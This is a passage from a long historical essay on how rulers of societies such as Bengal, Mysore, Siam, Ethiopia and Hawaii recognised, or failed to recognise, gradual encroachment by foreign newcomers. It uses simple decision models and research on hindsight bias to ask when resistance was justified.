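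He may also doubt that the losses will continue. Resistance saves nothing if the newcomers are going to stop anyway, so he multiplies the expected saving by the probability that he thinks they will go on. He starts at 30 per cent, which makes resistance worth 18, slightly less than he would lose by resisting. Each loss makes him more suspicious, but it also leaves him with less to save and a smaller chance of saving it.

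| Steps lost | Value left | Chance of success | Belief needed to justify resistance | Belief if it rises 5 points a step | Belief if it rises 1 point a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.60 | 33% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 92 | 0.56 | 39% | 40% | 32% |
| 5 | 80 | 0.50 | 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 9 | 64 | 0.42 | 74% | 75% | 39% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.40 | 83% | 80% | 40% |
| 12 | 52 | 0.36 | more than 100% | 90% | 42% |

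If his belief rises by 5 points a step, resistance first looks worthwhile after two losses and stops looking worthwhile after ten. The case for it is strongest after five losses, but even then he would give up 20 to save an expected 22, and a cautious adviser could easily talk him out of it. If his belief rises by only 1 point a step, resistance never looks worthwhile, because the level of belief needed to justify it rises faster than his own, even though he is learning the truth the whole time.

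Whether a defender fights therefore depends partly on how fast he learns compared with how fast power shifts. With these numbers, a defender whose belief rises by 3 points a step never fights, while one whose belief rises by 4 points has just enough reason to fight after four losses. If his belief started at 34 per cent instead of 30, he would fight at once, so a ruler who trusted newcomers slightly more because he classed them as merchants might miss his best chance.

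Britain in the 1930s learned about Hitler's aims fairly quickly. Powell quotes Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, who wrote shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938 that this might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards, but that people should not rush to conclusions. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the government became increasingly sure that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler. Because Hitler took large slices in quick succession, the British learned more about his aims than they would have from a slower campaign.

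Some leaders of the displaced societies also learned quickly, including Wahunsenacawh at Jamestown and Nōpera Panakareao after the Treaty of Waitangi. Bengal is a better case of slow learning, but its ability to resist did not decline steadily as in the example. The nawabs could probably have beaten the English on land at almost any time before 1757, but they lost that ability within the next eight years.

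### What the example leaves out

In the example, the defender's chance of success depends only on how much he has lost, but in practice allies can suddenly raise or lower it. Mir Qasim found two allies after the Company had driven him out of Bengal, which gave him another chance at Buxar. Miantonomi's chances collapsed when Wyandanch reported his plan to the English.

Reputation can make a small loss worth fighting over. Schelling suggests that a country that can't define its commitments exactly may benefit from being known as occasionally unreasonable, because an intruder then can't be sure that any step is safe. Fearon adds that a small people may fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subdue, and cites the Finns and the Chechens as examples. A defender with several neighbours might therefore resist even a small first loss to deter the others, though a defeat could encourage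 them instead.

The example also has a single defender who bears the whole loss. In practice, a banker or a chief might profit from a step in which the society loses 4. Powell describes a similar problem in which rival factions within a state cannot trust each other to keep to a division of power, which leads to a war that a united state would have avoided. In Bengal and New England, divisions more often had the opposite effect and helped the newcomers. The Hawaiian chiefs who approved foreign land ownership in 1850 expected to sell land themselves.

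Gains from trade might have been the main reason rulers did not resist. Alivardi Khan's Bengal received silver from the English every year, and Kalākaua's Hawaii grew richer after 1876. A ruler in that position may see what he has growing, rather than shrinking a little at a time, while the newcomers' share grows faster. To stop them, he would have to give up income.

Finally, resistance need not require a sacrifice of 20. *Salami Tactics* allows for sanctions and other non-military responses, and in the example any response that required a sacrifice of less than 2.4 would be worth using even against the first step alone. Schelling describes a non-military response from June 1945, when French troops were occupying part of northern Italy that their government hoped to annex. They had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped issuing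 supplies to the French army, which depended on them completely, until it withdrew.

Rulers in the seven cases often resisted small losses at little risk to themselves by withholding something the newcomers needed, as Wahunsenacawh did when he stopped selling food. Once the newcomers no longer needed anything from a ruler, only riskier forms of resistance were left.

### Newcomers without a plan

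The hypothetical defender only has to find out whether the newcomers intend to continue, but real newcomers often had no settled intention. *Salami Tactics* allows for this, since one success can create an opportunity nobody had planned for.

Often the government at home had not ordered the first step. Nicholas Anderson, in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, found that people on the frontier began nearly 25 per cent of the important cases of expansion by great powers without authorisation from the capital. This was most likely when leaders had little control over their agents and little fear of the consequences. His book *Inadvertent Expansion* describes how General Charles Napier took Sind, in what is now Pakistan, in 1843. The territory was the size of New York State and had nearly two million inhabitants, yet the government in London had virtually no knowledge of what was happening or control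 over it. London kept Sind anyway, because Napier had already beaten the local rulers and no other strong power had much interest in the place.

London did not plan the conquest of Sind, but Napier carried it out deliberately. Even so, the men on the spot could have narrow aims. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that since 1945 states have often seized small areas to be seen seizing them, often because of officers' career ambitions. Their evidence comes from modern armies, but private ambition mattered in Bengal too. In 1757 Mir Jafar promised the Company's officers enormous payments, which gave them a reason to depose Siraj whether or not anyone wanted to govern the province.

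In 1750 the East India Company's directors may well have had no plan to rule Bengal, which makes it harder to say what the nawab should have recognised. An accurate report from a spy in their London office would have reassured him and told him little about the next fifteen years. He would have learned more by asking what the Company's men in Bengal could take, who among them would profit from taking it, and whether London would make them give it back.

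Some of the best warnings did not depend on knowing whether anyone had a plan. The Maui petitioners of 1845 based theirs on how much cash foreigners had, and Makoare Taonui based his on the rising salaries of the men the Queen sent.

A warning about a plan was easier to dismiss. For example, Fujita Yukoku's claim that the Russians meant to seize Japan became less convincing once Russian ships stopped coming.

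## When rulers saw the threat but could not stop it

In every case that ended in displacement, someone gave a warning before the point of no return. A question mark below means the date is disputed or rests on weak evidence. The Algonquian case has two rows because Virginia and New England had largely separate histories.

| Society | First warning | Who gave it | First organised resistance | Probable point of no return | Years from warning to that point |
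|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Roman Empire | About 398 | Synesius, an envoy at the eastern court | 377 | About 470 (?); 410–430 on one view | About 70; 12 to 32 |
| Algonquian peoples, Virginia | 1609 | Wahunsenacawh, the ruler | 1609 | 1610 to late 1620s (?) | 1 to 20 |
| Algonquian peoples, New England | 1636–37 | Pequot envoys | 1636–37 | 1640s to 1676 (?) | About 5 to 40 |
| Bengal | 1751–56 (?) | Alivardi Khan, the nawab | 1717 | 1764 (?); traditionally 1757 | 8 to 13; 1 to 6 |
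| Qing China | 1793 | The Qianlong emperor | 1793 | No displacement | – |
| Japan | 1797 | Fujita Yukoku, a scholar | 1793 | No displacement | – |
| Māori | 1814 (?) | Ruatara, a chief, after hearing it from Europeans | 1844–45 | Late 1850s to 1864 (?) | 40 to 50 |
| Hawaii | 1837 | David Malo, a royal adviser | 1830s | 1887 to 1893 (?) | 50 to 56 |

Ruatara soon set his fear aside, so Rewa's 1840 speech is a safer starting point for the Māori, which leaves roughly 15 to 24 years. The range for New England runs from the collapse of Miantonomi's proposed alliance to King Philip's War.

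Only Wahunsenacawh, Alivardi and Qianlong ruled the country they feared for. The others had to persuade someone else to act, and even a ruler who agreed with them needed more than a warning to stop the threat.

### What a ruler needs besides a warning

To stop newcomers, a ruler needs enough force to defeat them or make staying not worthwhile, and must be able to do so again if they return. Wahunsenacawh nearly emptied Jamestown in 1610, but he could not stop England from sending more people. Hawaii's kings had little military force and relied on treaties and courts, which protected them better from foreign governments than from foreign residents.

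A ruler has to keep paying for his forces as long as his opponents can pay for theirs. After 1765 the East India Company paid its army from Bengal's taxes. Officials in Edo who agreed about the danger were divided over who should pay for the guns.

The people who share a danger also have to act together. Miantonomi's appeal failed because a neighbouring sachem reported it to the English.

Finally, to break with the newcomers, a ruler needs a tolerable substitute for whatever they supply. Arcadius could not dismiss his Gothic soldiers without another army to replace them. If Massasoit had broken with the Plymouth colonists, he would have faced the Narragansett alone.

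Losing one of these often means losing the others. A ruler who loses a rich province has less money for soldiers, and his allies then have less reason to stay with him.

### Why a faction joins the newcomers

States struggle to unite even when they all foresee the outcome. Suppose three neighbouring states each hold something worth 100, and each will eventually lose it unless they defeat the newcomers. Their chance of winning is 60 per cent if all three fight, 30 per cent if two do, 10 per cent if one does and zero if none does. Fighting costs a state 20. A state that instead sides with the newcomers receives 15 in land or money, which it keeps whoever wins.

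| How many of the other two fight | Expected value to a state that fights | Expected value to a state that sides with the newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 45 |
| One | 10 | 25 |
| Neither | −10 | 15 |

Whatever the others do, each state does better by siding with the newcomers. If all three do so, each ends up with 15 instead of the 40 it could have had if all had fought. A clearer warning would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the newcomers will take everything if they win. The states would need a way to hold one another to an alliance, such as a common ruler who could punish deserters.

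Real factions often had stronger reasons to defect. A chief might not live to see his society lose its independence, but a rival could attack him next spring. Some people could also expect to do well under the newcomers.

### Mysore

Tipu Sultan, who ruled the southern Indian kingdom of Mysore from 1782 to 1799, recognised the threat from the East India Company and spent much of his reign preparing for it. *History of Tipu Sultan* (Hasan, 1971) concludes from his letters that he was more aware of British designs on India than any other Indian prince. He warned the Marathas and the nizam (ruler) of Hyderabad, and tried to form a confederacy with them. He also trained infantry in the European manner, hired European technicians to develop industry, and opened trading posts abroad.

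Tipu's neighbours, Hyderabad and the Marathas, had good reason to fear Mysore more than the Company. His father, Haidar Ali, had risen from a command of 250 men to rule the kingdom, and had made enemies of both powers by expanding it. Tipu kept those conquests. In the 1780s the French commander Bussy considered uniting all three states against the English. But Gandhi's *Modern South India* reports that Bussy found Hyderabad and the Marathas had allied to destroy Tipu, a plan that he said "marvellously suits the English".

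In 1789 Tipu quarrelled with Travancore, a neighbouring state under British protection, over a line of fortifications. According to Scroll.in, the fighting that followed gave Lord Cornwallis, the Company's governor-general, the excuse for war he had been looking for. The Marathas and the nizam fought on the Company's side, and in 1792 Tipu had to give up about half his territory.

He then sought French help, sending envoys in 1797 to the Isle of France, now Mauritius, where the French governor publicly appealed for volunteers to help him against the British. About a hundred men came. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, used the appeal to help justify another invasion, which Hyderabad again supported. Company troops killed Tipu when they stormed his capital, Seringapatam, on 4 May 1799.

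Soracoe (2013), in *Tyrant! Tipu Sultan and the Reconception of British Imperial Identity, 1780-1800*, argues that governors-general deliberately vilified Tipu so that the British public would accept a preventive war as a defensive one. Tipu's search for allies made this easier. A ruler who openly prepares for war may give his opponent a reason to attack before those preparations are complete.

Hasan thinks Tipu could have won over his Indian rivals by returning Haidar's conquests, but that doing so would have made Mysore a third-rate power. Tipu could also have satisfied the English by becoming their client, but he would accept neither option. Hasan calls Tipu's failure "inevitable", which is fair for 1799 but too strong for 1790, when the Company was fighting alongside two Indian powers that might have stayed out of the war.

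Of the two allies, the Marathas had lost their independence to the Company by 1818, while the nizam's family lost control of its foreign policy but kept its throne for as long as the British ruled India. Siding with the Company therefore worked out fairly well for the dynasty, though it helped the British take over the subcontinent.

### Siam

Siam, now Thailand, survived though it had much less military force than Mysore. Its court had watched Britain defeat neighbouring Burma in the 1820s, and in 1855 King Mongkut signed a trade treaty with the British envoy Sir John Bowring. Hopper reports in *Why Thailand was never colonized* that the treaty limited Siamese customs duties to 3 per cent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. LSE's *The Bowring Treaty of 1855 and the transformation of Siamese/Thai foreign policies* (2023) disputes the view that Bowring used gunboats to extract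 these terms. Mongkut knew what had happened in Burma and China, so Bowring had little need for them.

Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn replaced a loose network of tributary territories with a central administration and fixed borders. He built schools and law courts, gradually abolished slavery, and hired a Belgian lawyer as an adviser because Belgium had no colonial ambitions in Siam. Haggard and Kang (2025) argue in *Survival through Reforms* that Siam's location gave it time to prepare and that reform then removed the pretext for colonising it.

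British and French records suggest that reform played a smaller part in preserving Siam's independence. Jeshurun (1970) argues in *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* that officials in London and Paris settled Siam's fate without consulting its government. In late 1892, as French claims on the Mekong grew, the Siamese legation in London asked for British protection, but Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, refused. By April 1893 his officials were advising Siam to give France land east of the river "and save the rest".

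In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. Siam asked about British naval support, received none, and had to surrender the territory. But Rosebery threatened war when he thought France was about to take Battambang and Siem Reap, two provinces much closer to the capital. He told the prime minister that he did not want another great military power on India's eastern frontier, and that British merchants had almost a monopoly of Siamese trade.

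The Siamese had some influence over these decisions. British officials suspected Bangkok of feeding their representative alarming stories. Even so, in July 1894 a rumour that Prince Svasti, a Siamese diplomat, was seeking a French protectorate worried them enough that they warned Paris. That November the foreign secretary told Svasti not to waste money on the army, since Siam could never hope to resist France.

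In January 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep out of the Chao Phraya valley, the centre of Siam, and not to help any third power enter it. They did not promise to defend it, and the agreement left the outlying provinces exposed. According to Country Studies, Siam gave Battambang and Siem Reap to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return for the Malay states it gained a large railway loan and jurisdiction over British subjects. Hopper estimates that Siam gave up about 40 per cent of its territory between 1893 and 1909.

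Many people in the provinces Siam lost were Lao, Khmer or Malay. Le Minh Khai notes in *The Empire of Siam* that some scholars call Siam a "semi-colony" because foreigners were exempt from its laws, while others consider it a colonial power. The kings in Bangkok saved the centre of their kingdom partly by giving up other peoples' land, where their control was weakest.

King Mindon of Burma, who ruled from 1853 to 1878, built telegraph lines and modern schools, but Britain still annexed what was left of his kingdom in 1885, so reform alone may not explain why Siam survived. Hopper argues that Mindon began too late, after Britain had already conquered part of the country. Another difference is that annexing Burma left Siam as a buffer between the British and French empires, while annexing Siam would have removed that buffer. Reform probably helped by making Siam stable enough to serve as one.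 In 1892, British officials thought it quite safe to leave disputed land on the Mekong in Siamese hands.

### Ethiopia

Menelik II of Ethiopia at first sided with the Italians. In the 1880s he was king of Shewa, in the centre of the country, and a rival of the emperor, Yohannes IV. Italy occupied the port of Massawa in 1885 and began moving inland. Menelik stayed neutral in Yohannes's struggle with the Italians in return for guns, according to McLachlan's *Armies of the Adowa Campaign 1896*. After Yohannes died fighting the Sudanese in March 1889, Menelik declared himself emperor. On 2 May he signed the Treaty of Wuchale, in which Italy recognised his title and he conceded most of the land it had occupied.

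Article 17 of the Wichalē Treaty had different meanings in its two languages. The Amharic version allowed the emperor to use the Italian government to communicate with other powers. In the Italian version, he "consents" to do so, and Italy told the rest of Europe that Ethiopia was now its protectorate. *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (1964) concludes that the Italian negotiator, Count Antonelli, was responsible for the discrepancy. Antonelli knew some Amharic, and he had turned an earlier Italian offer to carry the emperor's letters into an obligation.

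A church scholar named Atsme had apparently warned Menelik about Article 17. Milkias and Metaferia's *The Battle of Adwa* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that the article might weigh no more than a dime today but would weigh more than a thousand tons of lead in a year. Menelik had someone read him the Amharic text, found nothing wrong with it and imprisoned Atsme. The story comes from Atsme's own history, written after the war, so he may have made his prediction sound more accurate than it was.

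Menelik discovered the problem in 1890, when Britain and Germany answered his letters by referring him to Italy. He protested to the Italian king that August, repaid what he had drawn from an Italian loan, and renounced the treaty in February 1893.

He also kept buying weapons. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* lists Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy among his suppliers. An Italian estimate of 1887, which McLachlan reprints, put the number of men with firearms in the main Ethiopian provinces at 71,000. Only 28,000 of them had breech-loaders, which were much faster to reload than older guns. By 1896 Menelik's army had about 70,000 rifles in the field, and almost all the newer ones were breech-loaders.

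Italy tried to stop the arms trade by asking other powers to enforce a treaty restricting arms sales in Africa. Its foreign minister made the request in a dispatch that Fava sent to the American government with *Baron Fava to Mr. Gresham*. The treaty was meant to suppress the slave trade, and the minister accused Menelik of taking thousands of captives in a recent campaign and taxing their sale. The minister had an obvious motive, but he cited a French witness. Menelik was also a conqueror, and some of the peoples he ruled had little reason to want him armed.

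The Italians also tried to turn Menelik's nobles against him, but several showed him the Italians' letters. Others pretended they would change sides once fighting began. McLachlan attributes their loyalty partly to Menelik's policies. Menelik did not demand the annual tribute that the northern princes owed him, although his tax system brought in more than earlier emperors had received. The three states in the example had no common ruler who, like Menelik, could reward those who fought.

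Menelik marched north in 1895 with perhaps 100,000 men. The following February he camped near Adwa, facing an Italian army of 14,000 to 18,000 under General Oreste Baratieri. Both sides were running out of food, and on 29 February Menelik decided to leave the next day. That night, under pressure from Rome, Baratieri advanced in three columns over mountains that his maps showed poorly. One column went miles too far because two hills had similar names. By morning the Italian brigades were too far apart to help each other, and on 1 March the Ethiopians destroyed them one at a time.

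In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence but kept its colony of Eritrea. Menelik's victory secured that independence for about forty years. Italy invaded again in 1935 and occupied Ethiopia until 1941.

### What the survivors had in common

Tipu Sultan of Mysore saw the threat at least as clearly as the rulers of Siam and Ethiopia did. He was warning his neighbours years before the East India Company defeated and killed him, while Menelik of Ethiopia signed a bad treaty and jailed the man who had questioned it.

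| | Mysore | Siam | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Strong until the defeat of 1792 | Too weak to fight France | About 100,000 men, most with rifles |
| Money | Lost about half its territory in 1792 | Foreign trade grew after 1855 | More tax revenue than under earlier emperors |
| Unity | Neighbours fought for the Company | Princes quarrelled, but the king kept control | Most regional princes fought for Menelik |
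| Alternative to dealing with the newcomers | French help that barely came | British fear of French expansion | Arms from Italy's rivals |

The clearest advantage the two survivors shared was access to a second European power that had the means and its own reasons to help them. France wanted to help Tipu but had no army nearby, and he received only a hundred volunteers. Siam benefited from British threats against France, and Menelik could buy guns from governments that did not mind seeing Italy fail.

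Three cases can't show that having another power to turn to was decisive, because they differ in too many other ways, including the strength of the opponent. Italy had been a single country for only a few decades and was nearly bankrupt, while the Company had the revenues of Bengal. Ethiopia also had mountains and was lucky at Adwa. Another power's help was not always enough, either. Cambodia lay between Siam and Vietnam and accepted French protection to escape both, but that protection turned into colonial rule.

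A state did not need military strength to survive, since Siam survived without it. Recognising the threat was also not enough, because Tipu Sultan lost despite having recognised it.

### Whether earlier recognition would have created the means

Arguably, rulers who lacked the means to resist had only recognized the threat too late. A ruler who sees the danger ten years earlier has ten more years to buy guns and find allies. Two cases give this argument some support. Mir Qasim built a new army in three years, and Menelik used the six years between his protest and Adwa to acquire weapons and win over his nobles.

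Extra time helps a ruler more when he lacks something he can buy than when he needs his neighbours to trust him. Tipu had years to form an alliance, but his neighbours had feared Mysore for at least as long as he had been warning them. The Wampanoag lost most of their warriors to disease before Plymouth was founded, and no warning about the colonists could have brought them back. Even Japan, which heard of the Opium War within weeks, spent the next thirteen years arguing about how to pay for its defences.

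Recognising a threat earlier might even have left a ruler with fewer weapons. Menelik took Italian guns in the 1880s because he saw Italy as a useful ally against Yohannes. If he had recognised Italy's aims then, he might have helped Yohannes drive the Italians back to the coast, or he might have refused the guns and faced the Italians later with fewer rifles.

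## How hindsight distorts the charge of late recognition

Menelik looks far-sighted because he won at Adwa. If Baratieri's columns had kept together and beaten him, historians might well have blamed him for signing a bad treaty, arming himself with Italian guns and jailing the scholar who had warned him, even though he would have known and done the same things before the battle. Psychologists have tried to measure how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of those who had to act without knowing it.

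### The Gurkha experiment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids, and British officers learned caution only after several defeats.

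In the main version, 100 students in Jerusalem were randomly assigned to five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of them received a false ending. All the students then estimated from the passage how likely each outcome had been.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
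|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The 23.4-percentage-point increase for a British victory was the largest Fischhoff found. The average was 10.8 points across all his cases, which also included a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. But all 24 comparisons went in the same direction, even when the ending was false.

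The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won rated the officers' lesson in caution as more relevant than did students who read that the Gurkhas had won. A historian of Bengal could easily make the same mistake with Khwaja Abdul Karim, a Kashmiri who visited the European settlements there in about 1743. In an extract in *Allusions by Mohammedan Historians to Europeans in India*, he writes that the Marathas were as numerous as locusts but did not dare attack the few Europeans, because they saw how united the Europeans were. He draws no conclusion about who might rule Bengal, and he also admires the Europeans' gardens and neatly clipped trees. But to a reader who knows about Plassey, his remark about their unity sounds like a warning.

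Fischhoff then asked students who had been given an outcome to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked students to guess how others without this knowledge had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A historian who asks what Valens should have expected in 376 faces much the same task. However, the students who tried to ignore a British victory over the Gurkhas did so almost perfectly, putting its probability at 29.8 per cent, compared with 29.4 per cent among students who had never heard the result. Fischhoff attributed this exception to chance.

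Later studies mostly find a real but modest effect. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ignoring an outcome with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 (a difference of 0.60 standard deviations between the averages), according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12.

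Two reviews of the wider research agree more closely. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect size of 0.39 across 95 studies, with smaller effects for real events than for general-knowledge questions. A bias of this size could change a close judgement, such as whether Alivardi should have acted against the English, but it is too small to excuse every ruler whom historians have accused of missing a threat.

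### Signals and noise

Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias*, part of his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, that Roberta Wohlstetter strongly influenced his experiments. Wohlstetter, an American historian of military intelligence, published a study in 1962 of why Japan was able to surprise the United States at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. She distinguished signals, which are clues to the coming attack, from noise, which is information that is irrelevant or points to something else.

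Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American officials had plenty of signals that it was coming, but they had far more irrelevant or misleading information. Other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, and earlier false alarms had made people less alert. Wohlstetter found that messages later readers considered unmistakable were ambiguous when read alongside the other messages from the same month. Some even seemed inconsistent with an attack on Pearl Harbor.

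A historian who studies the fall of Bengal through the East India Company's papers sees mostly warnings of the threat from the Company. Alivardi's court was also receiving news of Maratha horsemen, Afghan mutineers and events in Delhi, and most of it was more urgent. Selective records can also hide evidence that rulers did recognize a threat, as when Chinese editors in the 1920s left out Qianlong's orders to defend the coast.

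Thomas Schelling warned against an obsession with dangers that are "familiar rather than likely" in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted on Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor* page. That criticism would be unfair to Alivardi, since the Maratha invasions were both familiar and likely.

Wohlstetter later described what she called slow Pearl Harbors, in which each change seems innocent but together they add up to a disaster. The Washington Examiner's *A Slow Pearl Harbor* (2005) quotes her remark that after each small change "even hindsight is not very clear". This fits the disagreements about when Rome or Hawaii passed the point of no return. Knowing that a country was lost makes the loss seem predictable, but it doesn't show at which step its rulers should have fought.

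### Newcomers who did not take over

Hindsight also affects which newcomers people study. Five of the seven episodes from the Goths to the Hawaiian planters ended in displacement, and writers who want a lesson about conquest naturally choose episodes like these, which means they select cases by outcome. If most conquerors began by building a fort, a reader who studies only conquerors will think a fort was a clear warning. To check this, the reader would also have to count the forts whose builders never conquered anything.

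The Portuguese settlement at Hooghly, in Bengal, began much as Calcutta did. Abd al-Hamid of Lahore, a Mughal court historian whose account appears in *Allusions by Mohammedan Historians*, wrote that foreign merchants put up houses there on the pretext that they needed them for trade. They then built larger ones, armed them with cannon, dug a ditch around the landward sides and cheaply rented villages on both banks of the river. He blamed the "ignorance and negligence" of Bengal's rulers. If the Portuguese had gone on to conquer Bengal, people would now quote him as proof that the Mughals saw the danger too late.

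The emperor Shah Jahan had the Portuguese trading post at Hooghly destroyed in 1632. His commanders pretended to be marching against another town, then blocked the river below Hooghly with a bridge of boats. After a siege of three and a half months, they drained part of the ditch and exploded a mine under a building full of defenders. Abd al-Hamid put the dead on the Portuguese side at almost 10,000 and the prisoners at 4,400. So when the English settled further down the river in 1690, Mughal officials had a good precedent for thinking they could remove a fortified trading post.

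Shah Jahan may not have feared a Portuguese conquest. Abd al-Hamid complains chiefly that the Portuguese kidnapped people and converted them to Christianity. The emperor could have attacked for those reasons alone, and so removed a threat without recognising it.

In Japan, the shogunate had long suspected that Catholic missionaries were preparing the way for a European conquest. After a rebellion by mostly Christian peasants at Shimabara in 1637 and 1638, it banned Portuguese ships in 1639. The next year it executed 61 members of a delegation sent from Macao to ask it to reconsider. It could do without the Portuguese because Dutch merchants offered the same trade, and in 1641 it confined the Dutch to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Portugal was probably too weak by then to conquer Japan, so the shogunate may have expelled people who were no threat to its rule, but nobody can test this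 because they left.

The Dutch lost their colony on Taiwan in 1662, after a siege of about nine months at their main fort, to Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty who needed a base against the Qing. Zheng was a newcomer too, and Taiwan's Indigenous peoples did not get their land back. Taiwan is therefore an example of a failed European enclave, but not of a society that escaped displacement.

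A fair base rate would include enclaves like these, as well as the many that simply went on trading. This rate is hard to calculate because it depends on which newcomers count as similar. By 1756 the Portuguese, Dutch, French, English and Danes had all settled along the Hooghly river, and only the English went on to rule Bengal. But one in five is a poor estimate of the chance that such a settlement would lead to conquest, because the English victory prevented the French from trying.

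Base rates can also become outdated. Until the 1740s, the record of European trading posts in India gave a nawab little reason to expect any of them to conquer a large province. The French success in Hyderabad in 1750 and 1751 should have made conquest look more likely, and Alivardi seems to have recognized this.

### What one warning sign is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that one foreign enclave in twenty will become a conqueror, and that a warning sign, such as a new fort, appears in 90 per cent of those enclaves and 30 per cent of the rest. For 1,000 enclaves, the numbers are as follows.

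| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future conquerors | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other enclaves | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

A ruler who sees the sign knows that his enclave is one of the 330, of which 45 will become conquerors. The chance of conquest is therefore

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.136

or about 14 per cent. The sign has nearly tripled the danger, but the enclave is still much more likely to be harmless. A historian who studies only the 50 conquerors will find the sign in 45 of them and may wonder how anyone could have missed it.

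More signs would help if they were independent. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 32 per cent, and a third to about 59 per cent. But real signs often occur together. A settlement that builds a fort will usually buy cannon for it, so the cannon add less information than an independent sign would.

If rulers expelled all 330 enclaves that showed the sign, they would prevent 45 conquests and destroy 285 enclaves that would never have conquered anyone. They would lose customs revenue and foreign silver, and many people would die. Mistaken attacks can also create enemies. When Romans massacred the families of Gothic recruits in 408, many of those recruits joined Alaric.

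Even so, a 14 per cent chance can be enough to justify action. If the kingdom is worth 100 to its ruler and expulsion is certain to work, expelling the enclave is worthwhile on average as long as he loses less than 13.6 by doing it, although he will be wrong about six times in seven. A permanent loss counts heavily in this calculation because it includes all the revenue and freedom the society would have had in later years.

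A ruler who mistakenly expels harmless merchants can also usually invite them back, as Aurangzeb's court did with the English in 1690. If he tolerates a conqueror for too long, he may be unable to correct that mistake.

This argument has limits, because a ruler could lose his country to any of several dangers. Alivardi could not send the same soldiers against both Calcutta and the Marathas. Expulsion may also fail, and if it worked only 60 per cent of the time, its average benefit in the example would fall from 13.6 to about 8. Milder measures are then easier to justify. The shogunate confined the Dutch instead of expelling them, and Siraj at first demanded only that the English pull down their new fortifications.

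A ruler could also wait for a second sign. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses a similar choice, in which an intelligence analyst must alert a leader now or wait for more evidence while the situation changes. Waiting is sensible only if the next sign is likely to arrive while there is still time to act.

### Prophecy after the event

Hindsight can also make recognition look earlier than it was. After a disaster, people remember warnings, invent them, or make vague ones more specific. A newspaper printed David Malo's prediction about the missionaries' grandchildren a year after those grandchildren had overthrown the queen.

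The writer may be misremembering rather than lying. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Ghulam Husain, who recorded Alivardi's prophecy after the conquest, had decades in which his memory could change in the same way.

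Rulers have a further motive to claim foresight. Abd al-Hamid, a court historian writing after the victory, said that Shah Jahan had resolved to deal with Hooghly before he came to the throne. He had good reason to say so. The order to attack is much better evidence, but it shows only that the emperor had decided by about 1630.

Some warnings look impressive only because people forget the ones that proved false. If advisers at a court warn against every neighbour, one of them will eventually be right. Fujita Yukoku's memorial about Russian plans now seems prescient only because American ships arrived decades later. Historians search harder for early warnings in countries that foreigners conquered than in countries where nothing happened, so nobody knows how many similar warnings proved false. Somebody warned of every displacement, but that does not show that rulers had good reason to believe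 the warnings.

### Rules for a fair charge

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to help them avoid it. Fischhoff reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that such warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people to reconstruct past points of view might. Anyone who accuses a ruler of having recognised a threat too late should therefore follow a definite procedure:

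- Use only information that could have reached the ruler before the outcome. The law has a similar rule, which Roese and Vohs (2012) discuss in *Hindsight Bias*, of judging people by what they could reasonably have known at the time.
- Count similar newcomers who did not take control, but only those whose fate people already knew. In 1750 a nawab could have learned from Hooghly but not from Plassey.
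- Set the threat beside the others that the ruler faced, and ask what he would have had to neglect to deal with it.
- Name an action that he could have taken, and estimate its cost if the newcomers had turned out to be harmless.
- Give little weight to a warning that first appears after the loss, and look for warnings from the same court that proved false.

Historians could also test themselves by making explicit predictions and checking them, which few do, according to *Predicting The Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025). Before opening a court's archive, a historian could write down what its letters should contain if the ruler did not know of the danger, and what they should contain if he knew but had more urgent problems.

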